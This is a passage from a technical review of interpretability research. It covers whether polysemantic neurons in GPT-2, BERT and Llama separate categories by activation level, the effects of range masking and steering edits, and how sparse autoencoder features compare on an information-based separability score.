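Another test in that paper depends on the scale of the embeddings. For each pair of tokens with the same activation, it subtracts the pair's cosine from the neuron's highest cosine and checks whether the difference is greater than the first quartile of the cosines. With GPT-2 XL's embeddings, 81 per cent of neurons in layer 0 passed. With three other embedding models, applied to the same tokens and activations, only 3, 9 and 15 per cent did. With the model that gave 3 per cent, cosines in an average neuron ran from 0.42 to 0.88, so the difference could be at most 0.46, which is below the first quartile of 0.52.

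The rise in similarity from the lowest group to the highest is more informative than either comparison with a quartile, because all four groups are the same size and random tokens would produce no rise. Pichat, Campoli and colleagues had found the same trend for pairs of tokens next to each other in the activation ranking. The pairs' average similarity barely changed over the lowest 40 ranks, increased more quickly up to rank 80, and rose most steeply over the last 20, reaching 0.48 in layer 0 and 0.55 in layer 1. The trend also appeared with the three other embedding models, so it doesn't depend on GPT-2 XL's own vectors.

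The trend is weak in most individual neurons. Pichat, Campoli and colleagues compared the 21 highest-ranked pairs with the 21 lowest. The highest-ranked pairs were more similar in 76 per cent of neurons in layer 0 and 82 per cent in layer 1, compared with about half expected by chance. The difference was significant in only 30 and 37 per cent of neurons, respectively.

It's hard to tell from cosine similarities how pure the top is, but invented values give a sense of scale. If similarity were 0.6 for two tokens from the same category and 0.3 for two from different categories, the layer 0 averages would mean that 16 per cent of pairs in the lowest group share a category, compared with 31 per cent in the highest. A group has 31 per cent if one category makes up about half of its tokens and four others share the rest. At the very top, where neighbouring tokens reach 0.48, the leading category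 would make up about three quarters. This would be a recognisable tendency towards the pure-top pattern, though still some way from P(c | a > t) ≈ 1. Similarity between embeddings can also reflect spelling or word frequency, so part of the rise may be unrelated to categories.

There is also weak evidence that activation level matters below the highest-ranked tokens. Across all ranks, neighbouring tokens had an average similarity of 0.38 in layer 0 and 0.42 in layer 1, compared with 0.365 and 0.395 for tokens anywhere in the same group of 25, averaged across the four groups. Tokens with closer activation levels are therefore slightly more alike, which wouldn't be expected if each group were completely mixed. Near-identical pairs such as "tobacco" and "Tobacco" may explain the difference.

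Pichat and colleagues find no direct correspondence between categories and intervals of activation for strongly activating tokens in general, but they find a weak, systematic one for the tokens with the highest activations. They call this "intra-neuronal attention" because they think a high activation singles out a more uniform subset of the words to which the neuron responds. The term is unrelated to a transformer's attention layers.

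### The group's explanation for the purer top

The group bases its explanation on a neuron's inputs. A neuron in layer 1 depends indirectly on many neurons in layer 0, and each strong connection raises the neuron's activation for a different set of tokens. Unrelated tokens can therefore reach the same moderately high activation through different connections. A token reaches the highest activations only if several connections raise its activation at once. Few tokens meet this condition, and those that do should have more in common.

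The group's explanation is reasonable, but such a coincidence isn't necessary. One large weight is enough to make a neuron's strongest responses purer, as in the two-feature neuron with weights of 2 and 1. If a single weight dominates, the top tokens should be strong instances of one feature, whereas under the group's explanation each should combine several.

*Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025), a later paper from the group, tests the idea of combined support in layer 1. The test uses the ten layer-0 neurons with the strongest connections to each layer-1 neuron. For each of these ten inputs, the tokens that appear in both its top 100 and the layer-1 neuron's top 100 form a set, which represents what the layer-1 neuron takes from that input. If the idea is right, tokens with higher activations should be closer, on average, to all of these sets.

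In 78 per cent of the 614 neurons that had enough such tokens, the ten tokens with the highest activations were closer to the sets than the ten with the lowest. The average difference in cosine similarity was only 0.027, and the difference was significant in 23 per cent of neurons. This is some evidence for the prediction, but tokens could be close to several sets on average without receiving support from several inputs. If the sets resemble one another, a token that belongs firmly to one will also be close to the others. The sets do seem to be alike, because in a further analysis of an averaged neuron with four sets, a single common factor explained 93.5 per cent of the variation in closeness.

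The same paper reports much stronger correlations, between 0.78 and 0.85, for neurons with exactly three sets. It averaged closeness over 612 neurons at each activation rank, from 1 to 100, and then correlated those averages with rank. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual neurons, so even a slight shared tendency becomes a smooth curve. A typical neuron could therefore have a very weak correlation even though the averages give one of 0.85.

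The group also uses the mixing result to argue about what the next layer receives. *Synthetic Categorical Restructuring* (Pichat, 2025) studied the transition from layer 0 to layer 1. According to the summary in *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, the tokens that a layer-1 neuron takes from one of its inputs don't form a continuous interval of activations in either neuron. One would expect this if a single later neuron can't pick out a middle band, but the analysis doesn't directly test whether later neurons read bands, because it compares lists of tokens without changing any activations.

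These papers all use the same model, the same two layers and the same activation data, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. No other group appears to have replicated the results. OpenAI has published the data, so anyone could do a first check with shuffled labels without rerunning the model.

### Limits of the top 100

"Low" activation in these studies means low among a neuron's 100 strongest tokens, which are about 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary. In the 614 neurons from layer 1, the ten lowest of those tokens had an average activation of 1.38, and the ten highest averaged 3.02. If a neuron had a band for months of the year around 0.5, none of the months would have been among the 100. The studies therefore show mixing near the top of the activation range but did not examine the rest of it.

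Keeping only a neuron's strongest responses also makes categories look more alike than they are. Suppose the activations in two categories follow bell curves of equal width, with means one standard deviation apart. If we keep only the tokens more than two standard deviations above the higher mean, the remaining tokens in both categories cluster just above that cut-off. Their means differ by only 0.3 of the remaining tokens' own standard deviation. The small gaps that Pichat and colleagues found are therefore compatible with larger differences across the full range of activations.

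Using one average per token also hides differences between uses of the same token. Pichat, Campoli and colleagues mention a neuron in GPT-2 XL that activates for "had" only in hypothetical contexts. The average for "had" combines those uses with all the others, so it can't show whether the two kinds have separate activation levels. When the category is a set of words, averaging probably understates the mixing instead, because activations for individual occurrences vary around each word's mean.

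The method also creates five clusters in every neuron, whether or not the neuron responds to five categories. If a neuron responds only to drinks, the method might separate wines, spirits and beers, and their activations might mix. That would not be evidence about how a polysemantic neuron arranges unrelated categories. Making truly separate bands look mixed is less of a concern. If a neuron had two perfect bands of 50 tokens, dividing them into five clusters would give a ratio of about 2.4, well below the observed ratios, even though clusters from the same band would interleave.

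The categories come from GPT-2 XL's input embeddings or from GPT-4o, and both roughly reflect which words people consider similar in meaning. Pichat and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron may group words in some other way, and suggest measuring similarity with the representations that each layer receives. They think this might reveal a closer match between activation and category, possibly extending below the highest activations. Deeper layers might also give a different result. The differences were larger in layer 1 than in layer 0, which the researchers take as a hint that the differences grow with depth, but two layers out of 48 are too few to establish a trend.

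## BERT, GPT-2 and Llama: a range of activation for each concept

Haider and colleagues studied other models and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They report that a neuron's activations for each category form their own bell-shaped distribution, with "minimal overlap" between categories. Their overlap figures partly support this for BERT and GPT-2 after training on the categories, but not for Llama, which had no such training. The neurons they studied are hidden-state components, mostly from the penultimate layer.

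### One activation per text

Haider and colleagues first released the paper in February 2025 and published the final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. They took their categories from five sets of labelled texts. AG-News contains news stories on four topics (World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech). Emotions contains short messages that express one of six emotions, and DBPedia-14 contains descriptions of 14 kinds of things, such as companies. IMDB and SST2 contain film reviews labelled positive or negative.

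Only BERT and GPT-2 were fine-tuned, or trained further, on the tasks. Haider and colleagues used versions of BERT that others had already fine-tuned. They fine-tuned the small version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 768 components, to write the correct label after each text. For Llama-3.2-3B, they put a few labelled examples in the prompt and kept 2,000 texts per category, using only texts that the model had labelled correctly.

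Each text contributes one activation per component. In GPT-2 and Llama, this is the value at the last token before the model writes the label. In BERT, it is the value at a special token that stands for the whole text. Near the end of the network, the hidden state at this position largely determines the label, so the activation may reflect the model's answer more than the words in the text. A component that separates sports stories from business stories at this position might respond in the same way to "goal" and "profit" in the middle of a sentence.

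Keeping only the texts that Llama labelled correctly probably also makes its categories look further apart, because it removes texts whose hidden states led to the wrong label.

Unlike the GPT-2 XL studies, this method covers the whole activation range, which is useful because lower activations also matter. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng report that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that lower activations often come from very different inputs.

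### Choosing the components

Haider and colleagues focused on the components that matter most for a category. To find them, they compared three saliency rankings, which order components by importance. For each ranking, they set the top 30 per cent of GPT-2's components to zero and measured how many percentage points its accuracy fell on the Emotions dataset.

| Ranking | What it scores | Loss on the target category | Loss on other categories |
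|---|---|---|---|
| Max | Average absolute activation over the category's texts | 73.5 | 10.3 |
| Probeless | Differences between the categories' mean activations | 52.4 | 8.6 |
| Probe | Weights of a linear classifier trained to tell categories apart | 5.2 | 1.8 |

They adopted the max ranking because it damaged performance on the target category most. But this ranking doesn't compare activations across categories, so a component that stays near 20 whatever the text is about will rank near the top for every category.

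This weakens the evidence that important components are polysemantic. On IMDB, more than 60 per cent of the top components for one kind of review were also top components for the other, whereas two random selections of 30 per cent would share only 30 per cent of their members by chance. But components that are always far from zero would also produce a high overlap, even if they responded to neither category.

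### What a bell shape leaves open

To check the shape of the distributions, Haider and colleagues rescaled each component's activations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then compared the share of activations below each level with the share for a bell curve. A component passed if the two shares never differed by more than 10 percentage points. Depending on the dataset, 94 to 100 per cent of GPT-2's components passed.

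One would expect a bell shape by default, because a hidden-state component is the sum of contributions from many parts of the network, and sums of many small, loosely related terms tend to have bell-shaped distributions.

It also doesn't show whether the topics are separate. All four AG-News topics could have bell-shaped distributions centred on the same value, which would be complete mixing, or on values far apart, which would be separate bands. In GPT-2, components 480 and 675 both have bell-shaped distributions and rank in the top 5 per cent for all four topics, but the topics' curves are partly separate in component 480 and coincide in component 675.

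Haider and colleagues argue that their statistics would have exposed a category whose activations formed separate clusters, but the 10-point test might have missed one. If half of a category's activations formed one bell curve and half formed another four standard deviations away, the largest difference from a single bell curve would be 9.9 points, just under the limit. The average skewness was close to zero, but this is also weak evidence, because components skewed upwards and downwards would cancel out in an average.

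Kurtosis, which depends on how heavy a distribution's tails are, is more useful here. It is 3 for a bell curve and would be about 1.7 for those two clusters. GPT-2's average kurtosis was between 3.0 and 3.9, so categories that split into two equal clusters can't be common.

### Two components in detail

The paper gives examples from two components, 1525 and 2587. They must belong to Llama, because GPT-2 has only 768 components. For each category, Haider and colleagues calculated a range from 2.5 standard deviations below its mean activation to 2.5 above. They took ten texts each from the bottom, middle and top of the range. Then they gave the texts to Google's Gemini Pro, along with the category names and the position in the range, and asked it which category the texts had in common.

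| Component | Category | Bottom of range | Middle | Top of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1525 | Sci/Tech | World / Sports | Sci/Tech | Business |
| 2587 | Business | World / Sports | Business | Sci/Tech |

For component 1525, the published examples from the middle of the activation range are three stories about microchips. Those from the top are about prices for wireless internet access, a phone company's shares and a messaging service for businesses. This looks like a gradual change from technology to the business of technology. A component whose activation rose with the commercial content of technology news would give the same result, without a boundary between two bands.

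The examples from the bottom of the range are less convincing. They describe gene-altered mice that could run for hours, a plan for soldiers to vote by email, and a record-breaking IBM supercomputer. All three would fit under Sci/Tech. Since Gemini knew where in the range the texts came from, its answers aren't independent evidence that the levels differ. A better check would include texts from random levels and not tell Gemini the position of any text.

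Even if the labels are right, World and Sports share the bottom position in both components, so the examples would support at most three bands for four topics.

### How much the categories overlap

An appendix gives overlap figures for every pair of categories in three of the datasets. The table shows the percentage of pairs in each overlap group.

| Model | Dataset | Overlap under 25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | Over 75% |
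|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | DBPedia-14 | 86 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| BERT | Emotions | 56 | 18 | 14 | 12 |
| BERT | AG-News | 52 | 20 | 15 | 13 |
| GPT-2 | DBPedia-14 | 67 | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | 22 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| GPT-2 | AG-News | 23 | 27 | 26 | 24 |
| Llama | DBPedia-14 | 27 | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| Llama | Emotions | 4 | 20 | 34 | 42 |
| Llama | AG-News | 18 | 26 | 28 | 28 |

"Minimal overlap" is a fair description of BERT on DBPedia-14 but a poor one of GPT-2 on AG-News, where the pairs are spread almost evenly across the four groups. It is wrong for Llama on Emotions, where 42 per cent of pairs overlap by more than 75 per cent.

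Complete mixing doesn't fit the figures either. If activation were unrelated to the labels, two categories of 2,000 texts each would have an AUROC within about 0.02 of 0.5, and almost every pair would be in the last column. Even for Llama on Emotions, more than half of the pairs are outside that column. Most categories therefore differ in their typical activation, often substantially.

A component has separate bands only if every pair of categories is well separated within it. On AG-News, at most 23 per cent of GPT-2's components can have all six pairs overlapping by less than 25 per cent, because a larger share would make the figure in the first column higher than 23 per cent. For Llama, the maximum is 18 per cent on AG-News and 4 per cent on Emotions. The true shares are probably much lower, since they could reach these maximums only if the remaining components had no well-separated pairs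 at all. For BERT on DBPedia-14, the maximum is 86 per cent, which rules out very little.

Haider and colleagues used AUROC to measure overlap, but the paper gives no formula for converting AUROC to an overlap percentage. A simple possibility is 2(1 − AUROC), with AUROC taken in whichever direction makes it at least 0.5. This gives 1 when neither category tends to have higher activations, and 0 when every activation in one category is higher than every activation in the other. It does not give the area that the two distributions share. For bell curves of equal width, a value of 25 per cent means that the means are 1.6 standard deviations apart and that the curves share 42 per cent of their area.

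If the percentages refer to shared area, 25 per cent corresponds to means 2.3 standard deviations apart. Someone using the neuron's activation to guess which of two equally common categories a text belongs to would still be wrong one time in eight. Many pairs in the first column may be further apart than this, but the column also includes pairs whose bands overlap considerably.

AUROC also ignores all inputs outside the pair, so Sports and Business could be perfectly separate while ordinary text overlapped with both. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) advises against relying on AUROC alone to judge whether an explanation fits a neuron. It covers 18 measures, and AUROC is not among the five that pass two basic checks on how a score responds to missing and extra labels.

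The appendix also pools Llama's categories from all three datasets. Of the pooled pairs, 43 per cent overlap by less than 25 per cent, a larger share than in any single dataset. Pairs of categories from different datasets must therefore tend to overlap less than pairs from the same dataset. Each dataset has its own prompt and possible answers, so a component might separate a news topic from an emotion because the model is doing a different task for each.

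### Fine-tuning and depth

The overlap is lowest in BERT and highest in Llama, as expected if fine-tuning pushes categories apart. Training a model to write "Sports" after some texts and "Business" after others favours different hidden states for the two groups near the output. If all texts with the same label have nearly the same hidden state, most components will separate most pairs of labels. BERT may be close to this on DBPedia-14, where it labels 99 per cent of texts correctly.

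The three models also differ in size, architecture and the token at which the researchers recorded activations, so fine-tuning may not be the whole explanation. Measuring the overlap in one model before and after fine-tuning would isolate its effect.

How well the topics separate also depends on the layer. Haider and colleagues plotted AG-News activations in all 12 layers of GPT-2. The topics' curves aren't distinct in the early layers, but they begin to separate around layers 5 and 6 and move further apart in later layers. The researchers' explanation is that early layers represent more basic features than a text's topic. The result is compatible with the mixing that Pichat and colleagues found in the first two layers of GPT-2 XL, although Pichat's studies used MLP neurons and much narrower categories.

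The appendix on limitations is more cautious than the abstract. According to the appendix, the distributions still partly overlap, so ranges can't completely disentangle the categories in a polysemantic neuron, and most results come from the penultimate layer.

### Range masking step by step

To remove Sports from a model by range masking, Haider and colleagues would do the following:

1. Run the model on the sports stories in the training data and record the hidden state for each.
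2. Rank the components for Sports and select the top ones. They used the top half in BERT and GPT-2 and the top 30 per cent in Llama.
3. For each selected component, calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its activations for sports stories.
4. Assign Sports the range from μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ.
5. When the model reads a new text, set each selected component to zero if its activation is within that component's Sports range, and leave it unchanged otherwise.

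Whole-neuron masking uses the same components but sets them to zero for every text.

For a bell curve, the range contains 98.8 per cent of the target category's activations, so the two methods do almost the same thing to sports stories. The difference lies in how many activations from other categories the range also catches. If another category has a bell curve of the same width, with its mean d standard deviations away, that share is:

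Φ(2.5 − d) − Φ(−2.5 − d)

| Distance between means, in standard deviations | Overlap | Share of the other category inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 93% |
| 2 | 32% | 69% |
| 3 | 13% | 31% |
| 5 | 1% | 0.6% |

The range has to be wide enough to include nearly all of the target category, so it also covers far more of the other category than the overlap might suggest. Even when the two means are two standard deviations apart, range masking sets more than two thirds of the other category's activations to zero. The means have to be about five standard deviations apart before masking leaves the other category almost untouched, and most pairs in Llama are much closer than that.

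A narrower range would catch fewer activations from both categories. Haider and colleagues varied the width in GPT-2 on AG-News. Accuracy on the target category was 78 per cent with a range of 0.9 standard deviations either side of the mean, and 61 per cent with 2.4. Widening the range to 4.5 lowered it by less than 2 more points, since few of the target's activations remained outside, but accuracy on the other topics fell from 93 to 88 per cent. Some activations from other topics must therefore lie well outside the target's usual range, as one would expect from partial separation.

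### Results of masking

Range masking usually reduced performance on the target category about as much as whole-neuron masking did, but it reduced performance on the other categories less. The losses below are in percentage points of accuracy, averaged over the categories in each dataset, excluding the most extreme values.

| Model and dataset | Target: whole neuron | Target: range | Others: whole neuron | Others: range |
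|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-2, Emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |
| Llama, Emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama, AG-News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |

The edit to GPT-2 on DBPedia-14 does nearly what the researchers intended. In Llama, range masking still cuts accuracy by about half to two thirds on categories it was supposed to preserve.

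For film reviews, range masking has almost no advantage over whole-neuron masking. When Haider and colleagues masked either positive or negative IMDB reviews in Llama, accuracy on the other kind fell by 50 or 27 points with range masking, depending on which kind they targeted, and by 52 or 27 points with whole-neuron masking. Positive and negative reviews presumably produce similar activation levels in most of the selected components, so the range for one kind includes almost all the activations from the other.

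BERT was harder to damage. Neither edit reduced its accuracy on other AG-News topics, but whole-neuron masking lowered the probability BERT gave to the correct labels for those topics by 7.4 points, while range masking lowered it by 0.9.

Range masking also harmed Llama's ability to predict ordinary text less than whole-neuron masking did. Haider and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a model gives lower probabilities to the words that come next. Llama's perplexity was 7.01 before any edit. In the AG-News experiment, it rose to 12.76 with whole-neuron masking and 8.02 with range masking.

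This improvement is only indirectly relevant to bands. The ranges come from activations when Llama is about to label a news story, and ordinary text may produce quite different activations. If so, few activations from ordinary text would fall within the ranges, even if the activations for all four news topics were completely mixed.

The researchers also tried narrower categories that don't need a classification task. They collected ordinary passages in which the next token was a particular pronoun, punctuation mark, bracket or verb form, with 500 examples for each. Masking "they" in Llama lowered accuracy on the other pronouns by 40 points with whole-neuron masking and by 9 with range masking. For "he", the losses were 10 and 7 points. The benefit of range masking therefore isn't limited to datasets with topic labels, though the categories are still defined by the next token.

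### Separate bands or fewer changes?

Since range masking changes fewer activations, what matters is whether it reduces side effects by more than the smaller number of changes would explain.

We can use the overlap figures in the range formula to roughly estimate the share of other categories' activations that range masking leaves unmasked. This assumes that the figures refer to shared area, that every distribution is a bell curve of equal width, and that each pair lies at the midpoint of its overlap group. The last column below shows the share of the damage to other categories that range masking avoided in the experiments.

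| Model and dataset | Activations spared (estimate) | Damage avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | 27% | 27% |
| Llama, AG-News | 21% | 27% |
| Llama, Emotions | 11% | 15% |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 52% | 90% |
| GPT-2, AG-News | 25% | 59% |
| GPT-2, Emotions | 24% | 57% |

For Llama, the damage fell by only slightly more than the number of changes. If the overlap figures are really 2(1 − AUROC), the estimates in the middle column fall by about half and the gap widens.

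For GPT-2, the damage fell by a much larger proportion than the number of changes. The spared activations may have been especially important to the other categories. But damage doesn't have to be proportional to the number of changes. Haider and colleagues found that GPT-2's accuracy on other categories drops steeply once whole-neuron masking covers more than half of the components, and they masked exactly half in these experiments. Near such a drop, sparing a quarter of the activations could avoid far more than a quarter of the damage.

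A random control would help to settle this. For each text outside the target category, it would set as many activations to zero as range masking does, but choose them at random from the selected components. If range masking still did less harm, the activation levels would matter as well as the number of changes. The appendices vary the width of the range, the layer and the replacement value, but don't include such a control.

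The layer experiments are the nearest substitute. Haider and colleagues masked the top 20 per cent of GPT-2's components in each layer, using Emotions. These are the average losses in accuracy over the six emotions, in percentage points:

| Layer | Target: whole neuron | Target: range | Others: whole neuron | Others: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 72 | 51 | 84 | 56 |
| 6 | 69 | 38 | 77 | 38 |
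| 9 | 51 | 57 | 44 | 44 |
| 10 | 43 | 53 | 14 | 23 |
| 12 | 57 | 57 | 6 | 5 |

Range masking reduced side effects most in layers 3 and 6. If separate bands were the reason for this benefit, it should have been greatest in the late layers, where the AG-News topics were furthest apart. In layer 3, range masking did 28 points less damage to the other emotions than whole-neuron masking did, although it still harmed them slightly more than it harmed the target emotion. In layer 10, it did more damage to the other emotions than whole-neuron masking did.

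In the early layers, range masking also did much less damage to the target, so its smaller side effects there partly reflect a weaker edit. The reduced damage is odd, because the range should contain almost 99 per cent of the target's activations. Perhaps the few values outside it are extreme and have a large effect on the model.

A comparison with steering also suggests that selective editing doesn't require bands. Steering adds the same vector to the hidden state for every text. Here, the vector was the target category's mean hidden state minus the mean for the other categories, multiplied by −2. In layer 14 of Llama, the researchers compared steering with a narrower form of range masking, limited to one standard deviation either side of the mean.

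| AG-News topic | Target: steering | Target: range | Others: steering | Others: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 3 | 95 | 16 | 19 |
| Sports | 98 | 98 | 1 | 34 |
| Business | 100 | 91 | 35 | 29 |
| Sci/Tech | 98 | 89 | 3 | 39 |

Steering failed for World, but for Sports and Sci/Tech it removed the target topic with almost no loss of accuracy on the others. It did this without checking any component's activation level. However, it raised perplexity more than range masking did, by 0.9 to 1.4 compared with 0.6 to 0.7.

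Haider and colleagues then combined the methods, steering a component only when its activation was within the target's range. For every topic, this disrupted ordinary text less, raising perplexity by between a quarter and a half as much as steering alone. But accuracy on the other topics improved in two of the four cases and worsened in the other two, so the restriction didn't reliably protect neighbouring categories.

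### Why zero is not a neutral value

Both forms of masking set activations to zero. This would make sense for a ReLU neuron that is usually off, but zero is not the default value of a hidden-state component. If a component's activations average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, setting it to zero moves it ten standard deviations from its mean, and later layers may never have received such a value in training. The max ranking makes this problem worse because it selects the components whose activations are furthest from zero.

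Zeroing large components also makes the remaining ones larger after normalisation. If the zeroed components accounted for 80 per cent of the hidden state's sum of squares, the others would be about 2.2 times as large as without masking. Some of the damage from masking may therefore come from this rescaling rather than from removing the intended category.

If a component did have separate bands, zero could also fall inside one of them. Masking Sports might then move the component into the band for Business, so the edit would replace one category with another.

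Since zero is an unusual value, setting fewer activations to zero doesn't always do less harm. In GPT-2 on AG-News, range masking lowered the average probability of the correct label for other topics by 22 points, compared with 16 for whole-neuron masking. The difference was greatest when the target was Sci/Tech, where range masking lowered the probability by 51 points and whole-neuron masking by 4. Range masking reduced accuracy by only 8 points there, so the correct label usually remained the most likely one, but the model was much less confident in it. These figures contradict the claim in the first version of the paper that range masking better preserved both accuracy and confidence for every AG-News topic in every model.

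A possible explanation is that whole-neuron masking removes the same components for every text, while range masking removes a different set each time. Range masking may therefore produce hidden states that are further from those produced in training, even though it leaves more of their values intact.

Haider and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing is not ideal and tested other replacements in Llama. One was the component's average activation on Wikipedia text. Masking whole neurons on AG-News with this average raised perplexity by 21 to 23, compared with 5.75 for zeroing. With range masking, the increase was at most 0.5.

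Their best results came from a method they call adaptive dampening, which multiplies each activation a inside the range by:

0.5 × |a − μ| / 2.5σ

An activation at the target's mean becomes zero, while one at the edge of the range keeps half its value. Masking one DBPedia-14 category this way reduced accuracy on the target by 93 points and on the other categories by 22. Multiplying every activation in the range by the same small factor reduced accuracy by 92 and 28 points, respectively.

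Adaptive dampening works well if the target category's activations are concentrated near their mean and other categories' activations tend to be further from it. This requires only a moderate difference between the categories' typical levels, so the method's success is just as compatible with heavily overlapping bell curves as with separate bands.

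## Ordinary neurons compared with sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to separate categories by combining many neurons into new features, rather than by dividing up one neuron's activation range. Many features still respond to several categories. A feature's activation level seems to give more information about the category than an ordinary neuron's does, but the categories rarely fall into separate bands. The inputs that activate a feature most strongly usually share a clear meaning, while those that activate it less strongly are more mixed.

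### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. An SAE takes the layer's activations as a vector x and computes each feature's activation in much the same way as a ReLU neuron:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

It then tries to rebuild x by adding up a fixed direction dᵢ for each feature, multiplied by that feature's activation:

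x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Training adjusts the weights wᵢ, the directions dᵢ and the constants to minimise:

squared reconstruction error + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The second term penalises activity, so most features stay at zero for any one input. The directions have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making every activation tiny and every direction long. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations for each input. There are usually far more features than neurons. The SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had 4,096 features, and they trained it on 8 billion activation vectors.

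The earlier example of three colours shows why the penalty favours features with a single meaning. Two hidden-state components represented red as (1, 0), green as (−0.5, 0.87) and blue as (−0.5, −0.87). An SAE can have one feature for each colour, with wᵢ and dᵢ both equal to that colour's pair of numbers. For a full-strength green, the green feature's activation is 1, and the sums for red and blue are about −0.5, which ReLU sets to zero, so the activations add up to 1. If each feature instead tracked one of the two components, the same green would need activations of 0.5 and 0.87. These add up to 1.37, so the penalty would be higher.

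Bricken and colleagues had also tried making a language model's own neurons sparse, even allowing only one to be active at a time, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things. They explain this with an example in which a model has one on/off neuron and four equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model's average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it responds to the first two, the loss falls to ln 2, or 0.69, so sharing the neuron improves the model's predictions. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations rather than predict tokens, so its training doesn't necessarily favor mixing features in this way.

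But SAE training doesn't use labelled categories either, so it can't guarantee one category per feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, warns that poorly constrained features can duplicate or absorb one another.

### Measuring separation in bits

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compares SAE features with hidden-state components. Several of the researchers also developed range masking. They used Google's Gemma-2-2B, with SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 features, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 model. Their five datasets were AG-News, Emotions, DBPedia-14, a set of words labelled with one of four parts of speech, and a set of names labelled with one of seven entity types.

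Their simplest comparison suggests that SAE features respond to fewer categories than components do. For each of four parts of speech, they listed the 80 components or features with the highest mean activation. About 38 per cent of the components on at least one list were on all four, compared with 18 per cent of the features in the 16k SAE and a still lower share in the 65k SAE.

To find out whether activation levels distinguish the categories that share a neuron, they calculated a separability score:

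1. Estimate the activation distribution p(a | c) for each of the k categories.
2. Average these distributions, giving each category equal weight, to get a mixture M.
3. Calculate the entropy H of each distribution and of M. Entropy measures, in bits, how spread out a distribution is.
4. Subtract the categories' average entropy from the entropy of M. The result is the Jensen-Shannon divergence: JSD = H(M) − (1/k) Σ H(p(a | c)).
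5. Divide by log₂ k, the largest possible value, and take the square root: score = √(JSD / log₂ k).

The score is 0 if all the categories have the same distribution, because M is then identical to each of them, and 1 if no two distributions overlap. Fereidouni and colleagues then averaged the score over all the neurons in a layer.

When the categories are equally common, the Jensen-Shannon divergence equals the information, in bits, that a neuron's level gives about the category. Squaring the score and multiplying by log₂ k therefore converts it to bits. Fereidouni and colleagues don't make this conversion, so the values in bits, in brackets below, were calculated from their average scores for Gemma.

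| Dataset | Bits needed to identify the category | Hidden-state component | 16k SAE feature | 65k SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 2 | 0.34 (0.24) | 0.54 (0.58) | 0.60 (0.72) |
| AG-News | 2 | 0.37 (0.27) | 0.65 (0.85) | 0.71 (1.01) |
| Emotions | 2.58 | 0.32 (0.27) | 0.43 (0.48) | 0.45 (0.51) |
| Named entities | 2.81 | 0.31 (0.27) | 0.58 (0.95) | 0.62 (1.08) |
| DBPedia-14 | 3.81 | 0.41 (0.62) | 0.62 (1.47) | 0.68 (1.76) |

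On AG-News, a component with the average score gives 0.27 of the 2 bits needed to identify the topic. If the four topics had evenly spaced bell curves of equal width, 0.27 bits would correspond to neighbouring means only 0.6 standard deviations apart. Someone guessing the topic from the activation would be right 43 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. For a 65k SAE feature, the means would be 1.6 standard deviations apart and the guesses would be right 68 per cent of the time, but neighbouring topics would still overlap by 0.42.

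Because the conversion squares the score, the average information over all neurons could be somewhat higher than these figures. Some individual neurons score much better than average. In the published plots for Gemma, both components and SAE features range from complete overlap between topics to clear separation.

The DeepSeek model gave a similar result, with average scores between 0.29 and 0.44 for components and between 0.60 and 0.72 for SAE features.

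### What could inflate the SAE scores

Some of the SAE advantage comes from a rule for features that are active for only one category. A feature that is active only for sports stories has no active levels for other topics, so the formula can't compare levels across topics, and Fereidouni and colleagues assign the feature a score of 1. This makes sense if the aim is to reward features with a single meaning, but it isn't evidence that levels separate categories, because activity at any level already identifies the topic. Hidden-state components are practically never exactly zero, so they can't benefit from the rule.

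The rule could in principle explain the whole difference. Suppose 54 per cent of the 65k SAE's features were active for only one AG-News topic, and the rest separated topics no better than the average component. The average score would be:

0.54 × 1 + 0.46 × 0.37 = 0.71

This equals the reported score. For the other datasets, the share would have to be between 18 and 46 per cent. An average that excluded single-category features would show how much of the difference comes from activation levels.

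The rule also suggests that the distributions leave out zeros, since otherwise every feature would have a distribution for every category. If so, the figures in bits apply only when a feature is active, and they don't reflect how often each category activates it. A feature that is active for half of all sports stories and one in a thousand business stories could have the same distribution of active levels for both. Its score would then be 0, even though any activation would almost certainly mean a sports story.

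Rare activations create another problem, because a small sample can make identical distributions look different. Suppose a feature is active on ten texts from each of four topics and its levels are unrelated to the topic. If we divide the activation range into 20 intervals, each containing about two texts, many intervals will contain only one topic by chance. The levels will then appear to provide about 1 bit of information about the topic, which gives a score of about 0.7. Fereidouni and colleagues smooth their distributions, which reduces the effect to a degree that depends on the amount of smoothing. The problem hardly affects components, which have an activation for each of the 120,000 training texts in AG-News.

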